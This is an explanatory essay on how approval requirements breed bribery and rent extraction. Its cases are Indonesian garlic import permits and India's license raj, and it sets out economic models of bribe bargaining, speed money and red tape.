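# Approval chokepoints as sources of bribery, hold-up and rent extraction

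## How the power to approve can be turned into money

An approval chokepoint exists where an action cannot go ahead until a particular person or office consents. Examples include customs clearance, building permits, driving tests and the second signature on a large bank transfer. The approver is whoever can grant, refuse or delay consent. Consent is valuable to the applicant, and the approver may be able to collect some of that value. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and import licenses, such as India's, were among their early examples.

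Approvals also exist to prevent harm. A driving test keeps untrained drivers off the road, and a discharge permit can keep a factory from poisoning a river. Economists have different theories about how far governments impose approvals for that reason and how far they do so for the income approvals bring to officials.

Under a human approval requirement, a newer kind of approval, an action initiated by an AI system takes effect only after a person consents. This again raises the question of whether others would pay approvers to influence their decisions, and whether some approvers would accept.

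### A trader and an import permit

Tempo's *Layers of the Garlic Corruption Scandal* (2020) reports that the price of garlic in Indonesia rises above Rp 50,000 a kilogram at the start of each year, while the same garlic costs less than Rp 10,000 in China. Competition would normally close this gap, but only firms with a permit under the government's quota may import garlic. At those prices, a permit for 20,000 tons gives its holder a margin of about Rp 800 billion before shipping and other costs. Most of that is rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to get someone to provide a service. Traders would import garlic for much less, and they earn the extra only because permits are scarce.

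In 2019 Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, named a member of parliament as a suspect in the sale of such a permit. Investigators alleged that he had asked several companies for Rp 3.6 billion for a 20,000-ton quota, plus Rp 1,700 to 1,800 per kilogram imported, according to The Jakarta Post's *PDI-P lawmaker, five others named suspects in garlic import permit bribery case* (2019). On the full quota, the per-kilogram charge comes to Rp 34 to 36 billion, bringing the total to a little under Rp 40 billion. This fits the figure for the promised bribe in Tempo's editorial *Scrap Import Quota*. It is about a twentieth of the margin, so the importers stood to keep most of the rent. Judges sentenced the lawmaker to seven years in prison, and his lawyers planned an appeal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Former PDI-P lawmaker sentenced to seven years in prison* (2020).

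Someone seeking an approval can pay anyone able to influence the approver. The lawmaker sat on the House's trade commission and did not issue permits himself, but the importer wanted him to pressure the ministries that did.

This is not unique to garlic. The World Bank's surveys of firms regularly include a question on gifts and informal payments for import licenses, and the Quality of Government Institute's *Giving gifts to get an import license* lists data for 121 countries.

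### What the payment buys

A bribe for an approval is extortive if the applicant is already entitled to the approval, and collusive if the rules would deny it. Indonesia's quota system, for example, obliges garlic importers to plant garlic. If an importer has done the planting and filed a complete application but still has to pay an official, the bribe is extortive. An importer who has planted nothing and pays the official to overlook it is paying a collusive bribe.

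There are allegations of both in Indonesian trade. An interviewee in Tempo's *The Dangers of Garlic Importation Using the Quota System* (2023) said that import approval should be issued automatically five days after the importer has met the requirements, even without the director-general's signature. Garlic importers had nonetheless complained to the national Ombudsman, and Tempo also reported allegations that officials had demanded Rp 3,000 to 4,500 a kilogram. If importers with complete files faced that demand, it was extortive.

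The customs service offers the other kind. The KPK alleges that a cargo company, PT Blueray, paid customs officers from December 2025 to February 2026 so that they would leave its shipments unchecked, and that suspected counterfeits entered the country that way, according to VOI's *KPK Reveals There is a Quota of Rp7 Billion Per Month* (2026). In June 2026 prosecutors asked for three years in prison for the company's boss. (The headline of VOI's *Boss Blueray Cargo Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* has him sentenced already, but the article beneath it reports only the prosecutors' demand.)

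This distinction goes by several names, including extortion versus bribery and harassment versus non-harassment bribes. Lawyers draw the line differently from one jurisdiction to the next, and a person can often be guilty of both offenses at once, as UNODC's *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018) points out. The economic test, whether the applicant was entitled to the approval, is clearer, but it too has borderline cases. *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous* argues that the line is sometimes unclear and that the dealings between the parties can determine which side a payment falls on. Speed money, a bribe paid to be served sooner, can fall on either side. It is extortive if the official created the delay to sell relief from it, and closer to collusive if the payer jumps ahead of others with an equal claim.

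Extortive and collusive bribes do different damage. Extortive bribes act as a tax on qualified applicants, while collusive bribes defeat the screening meant to separate applicants who meet a standard from those who do not. Angelucci and Russo (2017) write in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* that collusive bribes weaken the regulation, while extortive ones deter people from applying at all. An earlier version of their model, *Petty Corruption and Citizen Feedback* (2015), gives the details, and a numerical example makes it easier to follow.

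Suppose a permit is worth 1,000 to each applicant, applicants differ in their cost of complying with a safety rule, and inspectors catch half of those who haven't complied. With honest inspectors, complying guarantees the permit, while not complying gives a 50% chance of getting it, which is worth 500. So applicants comply if it costs them 500 or less.

If the inspectors instead sell permits to the applicants they catch, for the full 1,000 that a permit is worth, a caught applicant ends up exactly as well off as if he had been refused. The same people therefore comply as before. But the rest now all go ahead with their unsafe projects, half of which honest inspectors would have stopped.

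If the inspectors instead charge 1,000 to applicants who pass, nobody gains by applying, whether or not they comply, and the permitted activity stops. Angelucci and Russo therefore conclude that a government unable to stop both kinds of corruption should tolerate the collusive kind. They derive this by assuming that the official takes the permit's whole value, but report that it also holds under a more even split unless applicants have particularly strong bargaining power. Low collusive bribes are still worse than high ones. At a price of 600 in the same example, failing the inspection costs the applicant only 600, so only those who can comply for 300 or less will do so.

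Real firms appear to pay both kinds. Olimov (2025), in *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication*, surveyed 429 firms in Tajikistan about the years 2012 to 2014 and concluded that voluntary payments, such as those made to win a procurement contract, exist in the same market as involuntary ones, such as those made to get a tax report accepted. His division by willingness is close to the division by entitlement, but not identical. The evidence is also indirect, because firms would not or could not itemize their bribes. He had only each firm's total as a share of sales, and he inferred the two kinds from how that total varied with other factors.

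### The bargaining range

Two numbers settle whether a bribe is possible. The approver risks punishment: with a chance p of detection and a penalty F, the expected cost of taking the money is pF, and a self-interested approver will not take less. The applicant compares the approval with the next best course, which might be an appeal, a wait, another office or giving up the project. Call the difference V. A bribe b can leave both sides no worse off when

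pF ≤ b ≤ V.

Suppose the approval is worth 1,000 more to the applicant than the next best course (V), and the approver faces a 2 percent chance of detection (p) and a penalty of 10,000 (F). The expected penalty, pF, is then 200, so any bribe between 200 and 1,000 leaves both parties better off. Bargaining determines the amount. An approver who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 1,000, while an even split of the gain gives a bribe of 600. No bribe can benefit both parties once pF exceeds V, which here requires a chance of detection above 10 percent or a penalty above 50,000, with the other unchanged.

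V is easy to overstate because it is the approval's value over the alternative, which can be much smaller than the value of the approval itself. If an applicant is entitled to the permit and can get it on appeal for 150 in fees and lost time, V is 150. That is below the approver's floor of 200, so the two could not agree on a bribe. An unqualified applicant has no such appeal, and he has no reason to report the deal afterward. The victim of an extortive demand may well report it, so p tends to be higher for extortive bribes than for collusive ones.

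Aidt (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, gives a fuller version, with a tax collector as the approver. A collector who is caught pays the fine, loses the bribe and his post, and has to live on what he could earn elsewhere. With the numbers above, if his post pays the same as his next best job, the lowest bribe he will accept rises only from 200 to about 204, to cover the risk of losing the bribe. If the post pays 5,000 more, the lowest bribe is about 306. An expected fine of 100 for the applicant lowers the top of the range from 1,000 to 900. Secrecy narrows the range further, because go-betweens and concealment cost money and only part of the payment reaches the collector. The simple range also leaves out conscience, which Aidt allows for by assuming that some collectors will refuse a bribe of any size.

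Raising the floor prevents some bribes, but approvers who remain corrupt may ask for more to cover the greater risk, and Aidt notes that total bribe income can rise.

The same numbers show why a government struggles to stop both kinds of bribe through officials' pay. Angelucci and Russo assume that an official faces an expected sanction for a wrong decision. Suppose it is 200. To make him turn down 1,000 from an unqualified applicant, the government must pay him at least 800 more for a refusal than for an approval. But if a refusal pays over 200 more, he also gains by refusing qualified applicants, so he can charge them for approval. No bonus for refusals can prevent both kinds of bribe unless the expected sanction is at least 500, half the permit's value.

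### What raises the price

Aidt lists three conditions that corruption needs in order to last: officials have discretion, that discretion gives access to rents, and weak institutions leave officials with a reason to exploit it. Discretion here means that an approver can decide without following a fixed rule that others can check. The price of a single approval depends on four more specific conditions.

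One reason officials can charge for an approval is that it is valuable. Svensson (2003), in *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?*, matched data on bribes paid by Ugandan firms with the firms' accounts, and found that a firm's "ability to pay" and its "refusal power" accounted for a large part of the variation in what bribe-paying firms paid. Officials charged each firm as much as they could get it to pay, but they can only base the charge on what they can see. More than 60 percent of the Tajik firms Olimov studied misreported their profits for tax, and their bribes rose with the profits they declared but not with the profits they hid.

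The approver must also be able to refuse or delay. Delay is the safer threat, because wrongly refusing a qualified applicant leaves a bad decision on file, while a slow official can always blame a backlog. *Is Bribery Really Regressive?*, which draws on data from Uganda and Peru, models officials who shirk to invite a bribe, shirk further if the client declines, and cut the red tape for a client who pays. Red tape is procedure that takes applicants' time or money and does little or nothing to screen them. Guriev (2004), in *Red tape and corruption*, uses the term more broadly to include checks that do yield information, so a corrupt official can sell both less checking and silence about what the checking revealed.

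An approver's power to extract money also depends on whether applicants can turn to another approver. Transparency International's *Corruption at the point of service delivery/client interface* identifies petty extortion as most damaging where providers are monopolies or users lack the means to switch. Olimov contrasts a tax inspector with an official who runs a procurement contest. Every registered firm in the district needs the inspector to accept its annual report before it can lawfully operate, whereas a firm that dislikes the price of a contract can skip the contest.

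The last condition, a decision that is hard to check, affects both ends of the range. It lowers p, and with it the least that the approver will accept, which alone would make bribes more frequent but not larger. It also raises V by weakening the applicant's alternative, since someone whom an official has wrongly turned down cannot prove it on appeal. In Angelucci and Russo's model, only the official and the applicant know whether the applicant complied, and the government sees only the decision. Indonesia's five-day rule for import approvals is meant to make delays easy to check, because anyone who knows the filing date can tell when an approval is late. However, the complaints to the Ombudsman suggest that a clear deadline does not help much if nobody enforces it.

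### Rents without bribes

An approval can produce a rent without any crime. A town that charges 300 for a permit that costs it 100 to process collects a rent of 200. An approver whose post pays more than he could earn elsewhere collects a rent through his wages. Where the law allows, the rent can also come as favors, such as a campaign donation or a job for a nephew.

Lawful and unlawful rents can also turn into one another. Henderson and Kuncoro (2006), in *Corruption in Indonesia*, describe local licenses that bring in both official fees and bribes, and argue that local governments pay officials less because everyone expects the bribes. Suppose an official could earn 5,000 a year elsewhere and can count on 2,000 in bribes. The town can then fill the post at a salary of 3,000. The official makes no more than he would in another job, and the town saves 2,000. Looking for officials who live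 beyond their salaries would not be enough to find this rent, because it has gone to the local budget.

A fee of 600 and a bribe of 600 cost a trader the same on the day, but their later effects differ. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue that illegality and the need for secrecy make bribery much more distorting than taxation. Aidt adds that no court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so the payer may not get what he paid for, and that a treasury could have used the money to provide services or cut other taxes.

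Officials and existing permit holders who gain from an approval requirement have a reason to keep it in place and to spend money getting or protecting their share of the gains. Spending money to capture a rent instead of producing something is rent-seeking. Aidt argues that the most serious weakness in treating bribes as a way around bad rules is that corrupt politicians may have made those rules, and may keep them, because of the bribes they bring in.

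## India's license raj, 1951 to 1991

Between 1951 and 1991, a firm in India generally needed a license from the central government to build a large factory, expand one or add a product. It usually needed another to import machinery or materials. Critics called the system the license raj ("raj" means rule). *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India* (Rajan, 1988) lists further controls, including those on location, prices, choice of technology and credit.

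### The case for licensing

The main law was the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951. In 1966 the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans, asked the economist R. K. Hazari to review how licensing under the Act had worked. Hazari (1967), in *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, reports that officials said they wanted to direct investment toward the plans' priorities, prevent monopoly and the concentration of wealth, and protect small firms from large ones. They also wanted to help new entrepreneurs, spread industry across the regions, and ensure that factories were large enough to be economic and used modern methods.

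The planners also worried about foreign exchange, the dollars and pounds that India needed to pay for imports. Bhagwati and Krueger (1973), in *Exchange Control, Liberalization, and Economic Development*, compared ten countries, including India, and found that governments generally improvised exchange controls in response to outside events. Most policymakers doubted that exports could grow much, so they tried to save foreign exchange almost regardless of the consequences. They soon also used the controls to promote domestic industry. India tightened its controls after an exchange crisis in 1956–57.

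Hazari thought the distrust of markets behind the Act had been justified up to a point, because India lacked infrastructure that markets alone would not have supplied. He also credited licensing with encouraging businessmen to go into industry in the late 1950s, partly because they expected a license to give them something close to a monopoly. That expectation also gave them a reason to compete for licenses.

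Officials could point to faster industrial growth under licensing. An official review from the mid-1980s, posted by The 1991 Project (2023), an online archive on India's economic reforms, put that growth at 6 percent a year over three decades, against barely 2 percent over the previous fifty years. India had also become much less dependent on imports in critical sectors. But public investment grew over the same decades, so the comparison cannot show how much licensing contributed. The approvals Hazari studied broadly fitted the plans, but he thought most of the shift from consumer goods toward machinery and chemicals would have happened in any industrializing country.

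### From application to license

A firm needed a license for a "new undertaking", a "substantial expansion" or a "new article". Small new undertakings were exempt. The investment limit was Rs 500,000 at first, and the government raised it to Rs 1 million in 1960 and, for most industries, to Rs 2.5 million in 1964. Firms that already had a license did not qualify for the exemption. Officials treated an expansion as substantial if it increased licensed capacity by more than 10 percent, or 25 percent from late 1966. A licensed firm needed permission to make a new article even on its existing machines.

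From 1962 the industry ministry kept three lists of industries, which it could change every six months. It granted licenses for industries on the free list without consulting the Licensing Committee. It normally turned down applications for industries on the rejection list, on the ground that existing licenses already covered enough capacity. The committee examined applications for industries on the merit list one by one.

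The committee could recommend approval, reject an application or defer it, and an applicant or a state government could ask it to reconsider. From 1964, a successful applicant first received a letter of intent, valid for a fixed period, and got the license only after completing various preliminaries. Imported equipment then needed clearance from a separate Capital Goods Committee. Since imports made up about two-thirds of planned spending on equipment, an industrial license was often of little use without this clearance. Projects with a foreign partner needed a further approval.

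Hazari counted 5,774 applications from 1959–60 and from 1964 to mid-1966, excluding those the committee had deferred. Of these, 3,684, or 64 percent, were approved. Approval may still have been hard to get, because his figures don't show how long successful applicants waited or how many firms never applied.

The committee also had little information to work with. The summaries it received often left out the size of the investment. Applications stated how much power, water, rail transport and raw material a project would need, but as far as Hazari could learn, nobody had ever added up those figures. The planners had justified licensing as a way to match projects to scarce resources, yet they were not using the information that would have let them do so.

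### Import licenses and the capacity rule

Around 1965, the finance ministry estimated every six months how much foreign exchange would be available. It first set some aside for debt payments, embassies, food, fertilizer, petroleum and defense. It divided the rest among state enterprises, the official in charge of iron and steel, and imports of other materials and parts for private firms. *Import Control Policy* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan 1975) describes this procedure.

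Manufacturers applied for import licenses as "actual users", who had to use the imports themselves and could not legally resell the goods or the license. One agency had to certify that the goods were essential to production. Another had to confirm that no Indian producer made them. If one did, the import was refused, whatever the Indian product's price or quality. A third agency then issued the license. Where several offices had to confirm that no Indian supplier existed, the file went to them one after another.

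The agencies were supposed to favor the most important uses. But Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that every industry had some claim to priority, so officials fell back on shares that looked fair, based on installed capacity, employment or past imports. The Directorate General of Technical Development, which handled many of these applications, had over 5,000 production units on its books in 1965 and could not judge what each needed.

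Allotting licenses by capacity still leaves room for favoritism, because officials have to decide what each firm's capacity is. Suppose an industry has a capacity of 100,000 tons and receives import licenses for Rs 10 million. A firm with 10,000 tons gets licenses for Rs 1 million. If it persuades officials to record another 5,000 tons, whether or not that capacity exists, its share rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent. It then gets about Rs 430,000 more in licenses, and the other firms get that much less.

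*Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth* (Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki, 1975) reports that firms had reason to exaggerate their capacity in order to get more licenses, while officials refused to recognize additions to capacity because they would then have to issue more licenses. The official capacity figures could therefore be too high or too low, so the paper does not use them to measure idle capacity.

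Officials also largely ignored costs when making allocations. The same study estimated how many rupees' worth of domestic resources each industry used to earn or save one dollar of foreign exchange. In 1963–65, when the official rate was Rs 4.75 to the dollar, the figure was Rs 4.7 for coal and coke, Rs 18.2 for iron and steel, and Rs 53.5 for cotton textiles. The data were rough, and changing prices and technology would produce some spread in any economy. But the economists blamed the controls for the differences because they had also seen how officials made the allocations and knew that costs played almost no part.

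Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that when foreign exchange suddenly ran short, cuts under import licensing fell harder on small firms than on large, well-connected ones. This suggests that licensing hurt small businesses, contrary to its defenders' claim that it protected them. Bhagwati and Srinivasan add that small firms might not have done better in a free market, where they would have had to outbid the large ones.

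### The Santhanam Committee on bribery

In 1962 the government appointed a committee under K. Santhanam, a member of parliament, to study corruption in its departments. The committee reported in 1964, and the government accepted 106 of its 137 recommendations, according to the Indian government page *Santhanam Committee*. The committee's remit did not include corruption among ministers.

Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, reports the committee's estimate that import licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value. At the low end, a license to import goods costing Rs 100,000 was itself worth Rs 100,000, on top of the cost of the goods. Krueger more cautiously valued import licenses at 75 percent of the value of imports when she estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964.

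The committee blamed corruption on discretion exercised under scarcity, in an account that IAS Exam Portal's *Gist of Important National Administrative Committees Report* appears to reproduce. It described speed money as fairly common in granting licenses and permits. The payers generally wanted nothing unlawful, only for their files to move, and some staff habitually did nothing until they were paid. One senior official told the committee that subordinates would even hold back a signed order until the applicant paid. Those bribes were extortive because the decision had already gone the applicant's way.

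Other practices were closer to collusion. Businessmen obtained licenses in the names of bogus firms and traded those licenses, and some kept "contact men" who studied the tastes and weaknesses of the officials they dealt with. The committee could not believe that businesses were spending so much money only to get things done quickly.

Heads of department also told the committee that they could not act even against subordinates they were sure were corrupt, because the legal standard of proof was too high. The bargaining range for bribes was therefore wide, since the expected penalty was low and the licenses were worth a great deal. However, the committee relied on testimony and did not measure how often officials took bribes. It also insisted that a good many public servants kept to strict standards, including some who had every opportunity to be corrupt.

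### Licenses that kept rivals out

Hazari's inquiry examined the applicants, particularly the large business houses, which were family groups that each controlled many companies. Twenty-eight Indian houses received 38 percent of the investment that the Licensing Committee approved between 1959 and mid-1966, counting only approvals where the amount was known. Birla, the largest house, alone received about 14 percent of the total.

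Some business houses applied repeatedly for licenses to make the same product, and applied across a very wide range of products. Hazari concluded that they, and Birla in particular, meant to "foreclose licensable capacity". The method depended on officials counting all the capacity they had licensed, whether or not anyone had built it, when they decided whether an industry was full.

Suppose the planners want 100,000 tons of a product. One business house obtains licenses for 60,000 tons but builds only 20,000, while other firms hold licenses for the remaining 40,000 and build all of it. Only 60,000 tons of capacity exist, but licenses cover the full 100,000, so officials can turn away a new applicant. The house has kept out a rival without building the other 40,000 tons it was licensed for.

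Filing many applications also made it likely that some would succeed, and the house could space out the resulting projects to suit its finances. Applications that failed could stay on the waiting list, ahead of later ones from other firms. Established manufacturers could not easily respond, since they too needed a license to start making the product.

Hazari checked the accounts of several Birla companies that often applied for licenses and found that some had few resources to build the projects. One, Manjushree Industries, held licenses or letters of intent for products including acrylic fiber, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. In September 1964 it had share capital of Rs 5,000 and almost no assets. Another company obtained a license for industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the license to a tea company under the same management.

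This is strong evidence that a firm could hold licenses without being ready to use them, but weaker evidence that rivals lost out as a result, because Hazari did not trace the firms that might have entered. He called it an open question how far Birla's applications blocked others, though he thought it fair to infer that they tended to use up the available capacity in many industries. Birla's share of approved investment also fell between 1959–60 and 1964–66, while the combined share of the other three leading houses, J.K., Tata and Shri Ram, rose.

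The licenses had not spread industry very evenly either. Maharashtra, West Bengal and Madras accounted for about 46 percent of approved investment. Hazari thought wider access to electricity, more uniform prices for steel, cement and coal, and new industrial centers around public projects did more for other regions than licensing did.

Another committee, led by Subimal Dutt, the head of the government's anti-corruption commission, reported in 1969. According to the 1991 Project's summary, *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, officials had granted several licenses to the same business house in the same industry, often for excessive capacity and in collusion with the applicant. Firms had also used equipment import permits to expand beyond their licensed capacity, then asked the government to legalize the expansion. Those firms had reason to want leniency, and officials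 could demand payment for it.

The Dutt Committee nonetheless recommended keeping licensing, with changes. The government responded to the abuse of licensing by passing the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act in 1969, which required large business houses to get a separate government approval for major expansions. In 1970, the government confined the largest houses to core, heavy and export industries.

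### Delicensing and what it changed

The government had begun to loosen industrial licensing before the Dutt Committee reported. In May 1966 it freed eleven industries from licensing, including cement and small electric motors, after a committee recommended exempting industries that did not need imported equipment or materials. Hazari wanted planners to rely more on taxes, credit and the allocation of foreign exchange, and less on licensing procedure.

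In 1978, a committee under P. C. Alexander proposed replacing import licenses with equivalent tariffs and then gradually lowering the tariffs, according to The 1991 Project's *Report on the Committee on Import-Export Policies and Procedures*. The switch to tariffs would leave buyers paying much the same price, but the treasury would collect the premium that had gone to license holders and anyone they bribed.

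The larger changes began in 1985, when the government lifted industrial licensing from about a third of manufacturing industries. In July 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis, it abolished licensing for all but 18 industries. It also began to dismantle the import controls, which Irwin (2025), in *Dismantling the License Raj*, describes as entrenched and backed by powerful vested interests. As an early step, it gave exporters tradable certificates that entitled the holder to import goods, generally up to 30 percent of the value of the exports. Buyers of the certificates still paid for access to imports, but the market set the price and exporters received the money.

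The government freed some industries from licensing years before others, which let economists compare them. Aghion, Burgess, Redding and Zilibotti (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, used data on industries in each state from 1980 to 1997 to test whether the effect of delicensing depended on a state's labor laws. After delicensing, output grew faster in states whose labor laws favored employers than in states whose laws favored workers. Other rules therefore still affected whether firms found it worthwhile to expand once the license was gone.

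In *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions*, Chari (2011) found that removing limits on entry and firm size in the mid-1980s raised productivity in manufacturing as a whole. This is what one would expect if licenses had been protecting inefficient firms.

Bollard, Klenow and Sharma (2013), in *India's Mysterious Manufacturing Miracle*, are more doubtful. They compared productivity growth in formal manufacturing plants in 1980–1992 and 1993–2007 and found a large, though imprecisely measured, acceleration. Most of the gain came from rising productivity within plants of 200 or more workers, whereas much of it should have come from better firms taking business from worse ones if delicensing had worked by allowing that shift. They also found no robust link between an industry's productivity growth and delicensing, tariff cuts or the other main reforms. Even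 on a generous reading, the reforms as measured explained only a small part of the acceleration.

These results are compatible with those of Aghion and colleagues, because delicensing can change where output grows without explaining most of a national rise in productivity. The results are harder to reconcile with a large productivity gain from the reforms as a whole. The three studies show how much licensing may have reduced output and productivity, but none measured the bribes officials collected.

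Later governments shortened the list of licensed industries further. By the early 2020s it covered only a few kinds of product, including defense equipment, industrial explosives, hazardous chemicals and cigarettes. But officials kept discretion over some scarce and valuable resources, including radio spectrum and coal.

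## The claim that bribes speed up approvals, from 1964

In 1964, the year the Santhanam Committee reported speed money as an abuse, the economist Nathaniel Leff defended bribery as a way around bad government decisions. In one of his examples, retold by Aidt, Chile and Brazil both froze food prices in the early 1960s, during high inflation. Food production stagnated in Chile, where officials enforced the freeze, but rose in Brazil, where corrupt officials sabotaged it, to the benefit of consumers.

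The political scientist Samuel Huntington went further in 1968, when he held that a rigid, over-centralized bureaucracy harms growth even more if it is honest than if it is dishonest. *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?* (Kaufmann and Wei, 1999) quotes his remark.

The Brazilian officials let producers escape a rule. Speed money is easier to defend, because it may only speed up an approval that the rules already allow. Economists call the idea that such payments improve efficiency the "efficient grease" hypothesis.

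### A queue ordered by bribes

Suppose an official has two applications to process, and each takes 5 days. Waiting costs applicant A 2 a day and applicant B 10 a day. If the official takes A first, A waits 5 days and B waits 10, at a total cost of 10 + 100 = 110. If he takes B first, the total is 50 + 20 = 70.

Going first saves either applicant 5 days, which is worth 10 to A and 50 to B. B will therefore outbid A with a bribe slightly above 10. The bribe only moves money from B to the official, but putting B first instead of A saves 40 in waiting costs, which is a real gain. Either applicant could claim to be in a hurry, but only B will pay more than 10 to go first, so the official doesn't need to know beforehand which of them is.

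Lui (1985), in *An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery*, extended this reasoning to a queue that new applicants keep joining. Each of them values the license equally, but they differ in how much waiting costs them. An applicant either stays away or chooses a bribe before seeing how long the queue is, and the official places him ahead of everyone who paid less. The time he can expect to spend in the queue after paying a bribe x is

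W(x) = r / (m[1 − rB(x\*) + rB(x)]²),

where m is the average number of applicants arriving per day, r is m times the average number of days the official takes over each license, B(x) is the share of arriving applicants who join and pay no more than x, and x\* is the highest bribe anyone pays. An applicant who loses v a day by waiting chooses the bribe that makes x + vW(x) as small as possible.

Lui showed that this has an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their bribe, and that people who lose more by waiting pay larger bribes. The queue therefore forms in the order that minimizes the total cost of waiting for those who join it.

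For a numerical example, suppose a license is worth 1,000, one applicant arrives per day on average, the official takes a day over each license, and the cost of waiting is spread evenly among applicants between 0 and 1,000 a day. Lui's formulas then give these results:

- An applicant who loses nothing by waiting pays no bribe and expects to spend 4 days in the queue.
- One who loses 250 a day pays 222 and expects to spend 1.8 days.
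- One who loses 500 a day pays 500 and expects to spend 1 day, which leaves him no gain from the license.
- Applicants who would lose more than 500 a day stay away.

An earlier version of the paper, *An Equilibrium Queueing Model of Bribery* (Lui 1983), compares this queue with one in which the official takes no bribes and serves people in order of arrival. In the example, the licenses issued by the honest official are worth 250 a day after subtracting the cost of waiting. Bribery raises that to 307, but 114 goes to the official, which leaves the applicants with 193. As a group they would prefer the honest queue, unless bribery also made the official work faster.

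### Who sets the pace

Gunnar Myrdal argued in *Asian Drama* (1968), citing the Santhanam report, that corrupt officials may deliberately cause delays to attract more bribes. Suppose the official in the two-applicant example stretches each application from 5 days to 10. Going first is now worth 20 to A and 100 to B, so B has to pay over 20 instead of over 10. Even with B first, the total cost of waiting is 140, compared with 110 if the official took the applicants in the wrong order but worked at his normal pace.

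Lui built his model largely to test Myrdal's claim. In the model, a slow queue drives applicants away. In the example with the 1,000 license, an official who takes a day to process each license collects 114 a day in bribes. If he takes half a day, everyone joins the queue and he collects 227. But if he takes a quarter of a day, he collects only 32, because the wait is too short for people to pay much to avoid it. An official who wants bribes will therefore speed up a slow queue, but he will slow down one that already moves quickly.

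Lui thought bribery was unlikely to slow officials down. He assumed that officials find work a burden and would choose to do none without bribes, so bribery could only make them faster. But supervisors can make salaried officials work, and the case for speed money depends heavily on how fast an honest official would work. The table applies Lui's formulas to the same example, leaving out the burden of the official's effort.

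| The official | Days per license | Bribes per day | Applicants' gain per day, after waiting costs and bribes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and slow | 1 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Takes bribes, same pace | 1 | 114 | 193 | 307 |
| Takes bribes, picks the most profitable pace | 1/2 | 227 | 386 | 614 |
| Honest and quick | 1/4 | 0 | 833 | 833 |

(Figures are rounded.) Bribery more than doubles the total compared with the slow honest official, but cuts it by about a quarter compared with the quick one.

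Lui also considers an official who can demand a minimum payment from everyone in the queue. Such an official always gains by working faster, because shorter waits bring back applicants whom the payment would have put off. But Lui concedes in an appendix that if waiting costs are not spread evenly among applicants, slowing down a queue that some people already avoid could raise or lower bribe income. He therefore claims only that bribery can speed up a queue.

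Aidt, crediting Andvig (1991), notes that the result also depends on how the queue is organized. *The Pitfalls of a Partially Honest Bureaucracy* gives an example. In its model, officials award permits over time, some officials are honest, and applicants can reapply. Dishonest officials then use both delay and misallocation to collect more in bribes. Having more honest officials does not always make the outcome more efficient.

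### Red tape as a way to sort applicants

Bids reveal who is in the greatest hurry only if everyone can afford to bid. If B could raise only 8 in cash, A would win with a bribe of 9, and the cost of waiting would go back up to 110. Governments often ration a good because they do not want it to go to whoever can pay most. Kulshreshtha (2003) notes that bribery can undermine the social aims of public distribution schemes. He adds that even the models favorable to speed money imply that removing the bureaucratic constraints, or moving to market-clearing prices, would be more efficient still.

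*A Theory of Misgovernance* (Banerjee, 1997) starts from this gap between what an approval is worth to people and what they can pay. In its model, a well-meaning government wants scarce goods such as licenses, hospital beds or irrigation water to go to the people who benefit most. An official who cares only about his own income allocates them, and the government fines him if too many go to people who benefit little. The official can charge applicants money and impose red tape, which in the model only wastes their time.

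Suppose there are 100 licenses and 150 applicants. A license is worth 1,000 to 50 of the applicants and 400 to the other 100, but nobody can pay more than 300. At a price of 300 everyone applies, so the price alone can't separate the two groups. The official could instead offer a choice between a guaranteed license for 300 and a lottery with a 50 percent chance of winning, in which only the winners pay, at 200 each. The 100 applicants who value a license less will settle for the lottery, and the official collects 25,000 without wasting anyone's time.

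But the official can collect more if he keeps the lottery price at 300 and adds a pointless procedure to the certain license, which wastes 50 worth of each applicant's time. Those who value a license less still choose the lottery, while the other 50 applicants go through the procedure. The official now collects 30,000, and the applicants lose 2,500 worth of time.

Banerjee finds that this red tape disappears if the official shares the government's aims. A government that cares only about money also produces less red tape, and often none, because it has no reason to fine the official over who gets the licenses. The official then has less need to sort applicants. Wasteful procedure can therefore come from a well-meaning government's attempt to control a selfish official, as well as from officials threatening delay.

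Guriev (2000), in *A theory of informative red tape*, an early version of his 2004 article, considers checks that do reveal something about applicants. He points out that those who should not get an approval may be willing to pay the most for it. For instance, a factory that plans to pollute heavily may gain more from a discharge permit than a clean factory does. Bidding would then put the wrong applicant first, so some checking is worthwhile.

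In Guriev's model, qualified applicants always pass the official's tests, and more tests catch more of the unqualified. The official can take bribes both for running fewer tests and for hiding a failure, and the income from hiding failures gives him a reason to test too much. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are unqualified, a short test catches 10 of them, a long test catches 16, and each applicant caught will pay 500 to have the failure hidden. The long test raises the official's possible income from hiding failures from 5,000 to 8,000, but all 100 applicants have to take it. Guriev concludes that a government can cope with either kind of bribery alone, but that the two together lead to too much red tape. This holds even if the official's pay is set so that he never hides a failure.

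Guriev also objects that Huntington doesn't explain who introduced a rigid rule that serves no purpose, or why the government doesn't repeal it. If the rule does serve a purpose, Guriev argues, a bribe to get around it benefits the two people involved and harms everyone else.

### Firm surveys on bribes and lost time

Kaufmann and Wei add that officials can tailor red tape to each firm. In their model, the official first threatens a firm with as much trouble as it will tolerate before giving up, and the firm then pays to reduce that trouble. Suppose he tells one firm that its permit will take 20 days and another, with more at stake, that its permit will take 60. The first pays 10 and waits 15 days, while the second pays 40 and waits 40 days. Both managers can truthfully say that the bribe saved time, even though the firm that paid more waited longer.

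Kaufmann and Wei tested whether firms fit this pattern using three international surveys from the mid-1990s. One, by the World Bank, asked 3,866 firms in 73 countries how common bribes were in their line of business and how much of their senior managers' time was spent negotiating with officials. Among firms in the same country, each step up the six-point bribery scale was associated with managers spending about 2 percentage points more of their time on these negotiations.

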